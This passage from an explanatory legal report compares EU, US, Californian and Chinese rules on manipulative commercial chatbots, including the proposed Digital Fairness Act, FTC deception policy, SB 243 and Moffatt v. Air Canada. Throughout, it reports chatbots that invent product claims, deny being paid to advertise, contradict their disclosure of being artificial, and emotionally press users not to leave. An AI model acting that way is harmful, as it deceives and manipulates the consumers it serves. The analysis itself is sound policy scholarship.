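The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits Nora's case much better. It doesn't require significant harm. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or deceives the average consumer even with accurate facts, and is likely to lead her to make a purchase or other transactional decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. Hiding a commercial motive can also be a misleading omission, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which describes the tests a planned new law would carry over. The directive also covers traders outside the EU who target consumers there.

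If the shop sold to EU customers, its false claims about returns and stock would very probably break these rules, even if nobody at the shop had told the chatbot to make them. The hidden own-brand instruction is a less clear case, since customers may expect a shop to favour its own goods. The unlabelled book chatbot would be more likely to break the rules, because shoppers had no reason to suspect that somebody was paying for the recommendation.

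A label would strengthen the bookshop's defence, even though it barely changed what people chose in the experiment. The law's average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, and so would read the label. But in the Compass Banca case of November 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. A regulator could use that ruling to argue that a label isn't enough if the chatbot explains it away.

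### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the directive's rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new duties for digital businesses. In early December the proposal still had to pass through the EU's legislative procedure, as the law firm Kennedy van der Laan noted in *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act's rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

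The proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the EU's existing ban on dark patterns applies only to online platforms, while the new one would cover any trader with an online interface. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that a blacklist would name ten dark patterns, including false claims of scarcity. Under that blacklist, a regulator who found three hundred Corvos in the warehouse of Nora's shop would have little more to prove.

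Companion apps would have to let users switch off features that simulate a relationship, such as persistent prompts to keep talking. Some members of the European Parliament consider this too weak. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, objects that hiding an off switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user. Her group wants such features off until the user asks for them.

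The rules for agents that buy things are stricter. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that a user could let an agent make purchases without asking her. But if the agent's provider was paid for proposing a purchase, or had a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation every time. The firm points out that a shop's own agent might then never be able to buy from the shop's catalogue without the user's confirmation.

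A less prominent article could matter more for hidden steering. Courts and authorities could use it to order a company to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, subject to trade secret protection. An investigator might then obtain a system prompt that outsiders can't get today.

The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal dropped it. The proposal keeps only a ban on advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data such as health or religion. The EU's list of sensitive data doesn't include being short of money. If a chatbot inferred from an adult's messages that she was broke and recommended a lender, this ban probably wouldn't stop it, though the general rules on manipulation might.

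### Deception and disguised advertising in the United States

The main federal rule in the US is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a shop couldn't excuse its chatbot's invented story about dogs by blaming the model.

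The FTC's 2015 policy on disguised advertising covers hidden sponsorship, treating an advertisement as deceptive if people would mistake it for something else, such as independent advice, even when every claim about the product is true. In May 2023 Michael Atleson, an FTC lawyer, applied these principles to chatbots in a post called *The Luring Test*. He warned companies against using people's trust in AI to steer them into harmful decisions, and wrote that users should know if a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation. The post was a staff warning and created no new rule.

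A disclosure also has to be one that people notice. Many participants in the advertising experiment missed the one they were shown. The slides for *Ads That Talk Back* by Tang, Sun and colleagues describe a participant who asked the chatbot if it was being paid to advertise and complained that it said no. A company whose chatbot gave that answer could hardly defend itself by pointing to a notice elsewhere on the screen.

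In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm and what they tell users and parents. The FTC uses such orders to collect information, not to allege that the companies broke the law.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever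 is greater.

A court might have to decide whether a notice is still "clear" after it has scrolled out of sight and the chatbot has contradicted it, as Big sis Billie did with Thongbue Wongbandue. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but legislators removed this restriction. The final version therefore does little about a chatbot that admits it is artificial and pleads with an adult not to leave.

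China's rules for human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address the user's emotional relationship with the service. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. A companion that describes grabbing the user's arm when he says goodbye would be hard to reconcile with that last provision, but it is less clear whether a promise of "one more thing" counts as obstruction.

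A US federal bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would go further by banning chatbot advertising to minors. Senator Edward Markey introduced it in 2026 after questioning seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards. It was still a proposal in October, when Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) wrote *Monetizing Intelligence*. According to their paper, OpenAI reported at the end of August that ads in ChatGPT were earning $1 billion a year at their current rate.

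### When a company answers for its chatbot

To get her money back, Nora would normally need to bring her own claim, because a regulator's fine doesn't repay her. The best-known example of such a claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

When Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could pay the full fare and apply for the cheaper bereavement rate within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, which was stated on a page the chatbot had linked to. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

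Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The correct page elsewhere on the website did not excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to know that the page was more reliable than the chatbot. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

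The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies well beyond airlines because liability didn't depend on deceit or a faulty instruction. The decision doesn't settle what a chatbot's supplier owes, because Moffatt brought a claim only against Air Canada.

Later cases have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned about its errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Moffatt had no such warning and believed what he read. A general warning may therefore protect the developer of a general chatbot better than a company whose chatbot answers questions about the company's prices.

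That same month, a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.ai, killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product and allowed claims against the company over its design. The judge also allowed claims against Google, which Garcia accused of contributing technology to the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how to divide the responsibility.

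### Who pays when several companies are involved?

Suppose a travel site runs a chatbot on another company's model, and a hotel pays the site to recommend it. The chatbot tells Nora that the hotel has a free airport shuttle. It doesn't, and she spends €80 on taxis.

Nora's easiest claim is against the travel site. It chose the chatbot, she dealt with it directly, and the reasoning in Moffatt's case fits her claim well. The site may then try to recover the money from the hotel if the hotel supplied a false description, or from the model's developer if the model invented the shuttle. But developers' contracts often limit their liability and make customers responsible for checking the output, so if the model invented the shuttle, the site will probably bear the loss. Nora could also pursue the hotel or the developer herself, but she would have to find out which one was at fault, and she couldn't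 tell that from the chatbot's reply.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would give a company that is liable for an unfair online practice the right to recover money from business partners who contributed to it. William Fry expects this right to feature in negotiations between companies that deploy agents and those that supply the models. The right would determine who pays in the end, but it wouldn't replace Nora's own claim.

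The developer is more exposed to liability for physical injuries. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people can claim from the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost on a bad purchase. It might help someone poisoned after following a chatbot's advice, if they could prove that the chatbot was defective, but it wouldn't help Nora with the taxis or the Corvo.

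In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court held that under a computer-crime law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The European proposal similarly treats what the agent does as the consumer's act. This makes sense for a purchase the consumer wanted, but if the agent misreads the instructions and buys the wrong thing, the proposal leaves the question of who bears the loss to 27 national legal systems.

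All of this assumes that the defendant can be found. Fraud laws already cover romance-baiting, but victims have trouble finding the criminals and any remaining money.

### Do small losses slip through?

The table compares how serious the harm must be under each law, and what a company risks.

| Law | Harm required | Who can act | Maximum penalty or award |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Significant | Regulators | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
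| EU consumer law now | No threshold | Regulators, consumers and competitors | Varies by country; in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | No general threshold | The same, plus the European Commission in very large cases | 6% of worldwide turnover in the Commission's cases |
| US ban on deceptive practices | No threshold | The FTC | Usually no fine for a first violation |
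| California's SB 243 | An actual injury | The injured person | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater |

Critics of the AI Act's threshold are right that it can miss harm that is small for each person but large in total. The European Commission estimates that manipulative online tactics cost consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. That is roughly €23 each for about 450 million people. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected helps determine whether harm is significant, but the effect on each individual must also be significant. On that reading, a loss of £50 by each of a million customers would not count as significant harm.

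The defence of the threshold is that consumer law already covers smaller harms. The European Commission notes that consumer law has no such threshold but covers a narrower range of people and situations. To call a practice unfair rather than deceptive, the FTC must show substantial injury, but its 1980 policy accepts that a small harm to many people can qualify.

So the law mostly covers small losses, but the companies that cause them may well go unpunished. A customer who overpaid by £50 is unlikely to sue, even if she finds out. The proposed European reforms would partly address this by letting the Commission investigate a large company whose conduct harms consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, and require it to explain its algorithms. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* adds that if the Commission found a violation, national courts would have to accept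 that finding when customers sued over the same practice. Customers would still have to prove their losses. National regulators would remain responsible for a shop the size of Nora's, and would have to detect the violation before they could act.

### Would a broader ban catch honest persuasion?

Removing the harm threshold from the AI Act could extend its ban to helpful chatbots. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and place it outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause significant harm. Without the threshold, its operator would need another exception or would face the same fines as a company pushing ruinous loans.

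Ordinary selling is less likely to be banned if the law considers how the chatbot persuades. If changing someone's decision were enough to break the law, even Claude's factual appeals for Save the Children would be an offence. Under the AI Act and the consumer directive, the person must also have been misled or made less able to make an informed decision, and true, relevant facts normally help people make informed decisions.

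The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as transparent and accurate, which is workable, but also as aligning the interests of both parties. Plenty of honest selling wouldn't meet that last requirement, because the shop wants a higher price than the customer does. A regulator who took it literally could object to any seller that puts its own profit first.

The EU's consumer directive has banned misleading practices since 2005 without a threshold of significant harm, and shops still advertise, which suggests that such a ban needn't stop ordinary advertising. The directive also has a blacklist that clearly identifies which tactics to avoid. The new proposal's ban on interfaces that "manipulate" is vaguer, and it will probably be harder to apply to chatbots than to websites because chatbots compose a different sales pitch for each customer. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act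 and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome much of the proposal but ask whether it can protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

Bans on advertising itself, such as Markey's for minors, have a different drawback: they also remove honest advertisements and the money these bring in. Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of a chatbot company that earns money from both subscriptions and advertising. In some settings, a moderate limit on advertising left consumers better off overall than either no limit or a complete ban, because some of the revenue paid for a useful service for people who wouldn't subscribe. The model includes only one company, with no competitors. It covers the trade-off between the service's quality and its price, but not whether a 13-year-old can recognise an advertisement that a chatbot she trusts works into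 an answer.
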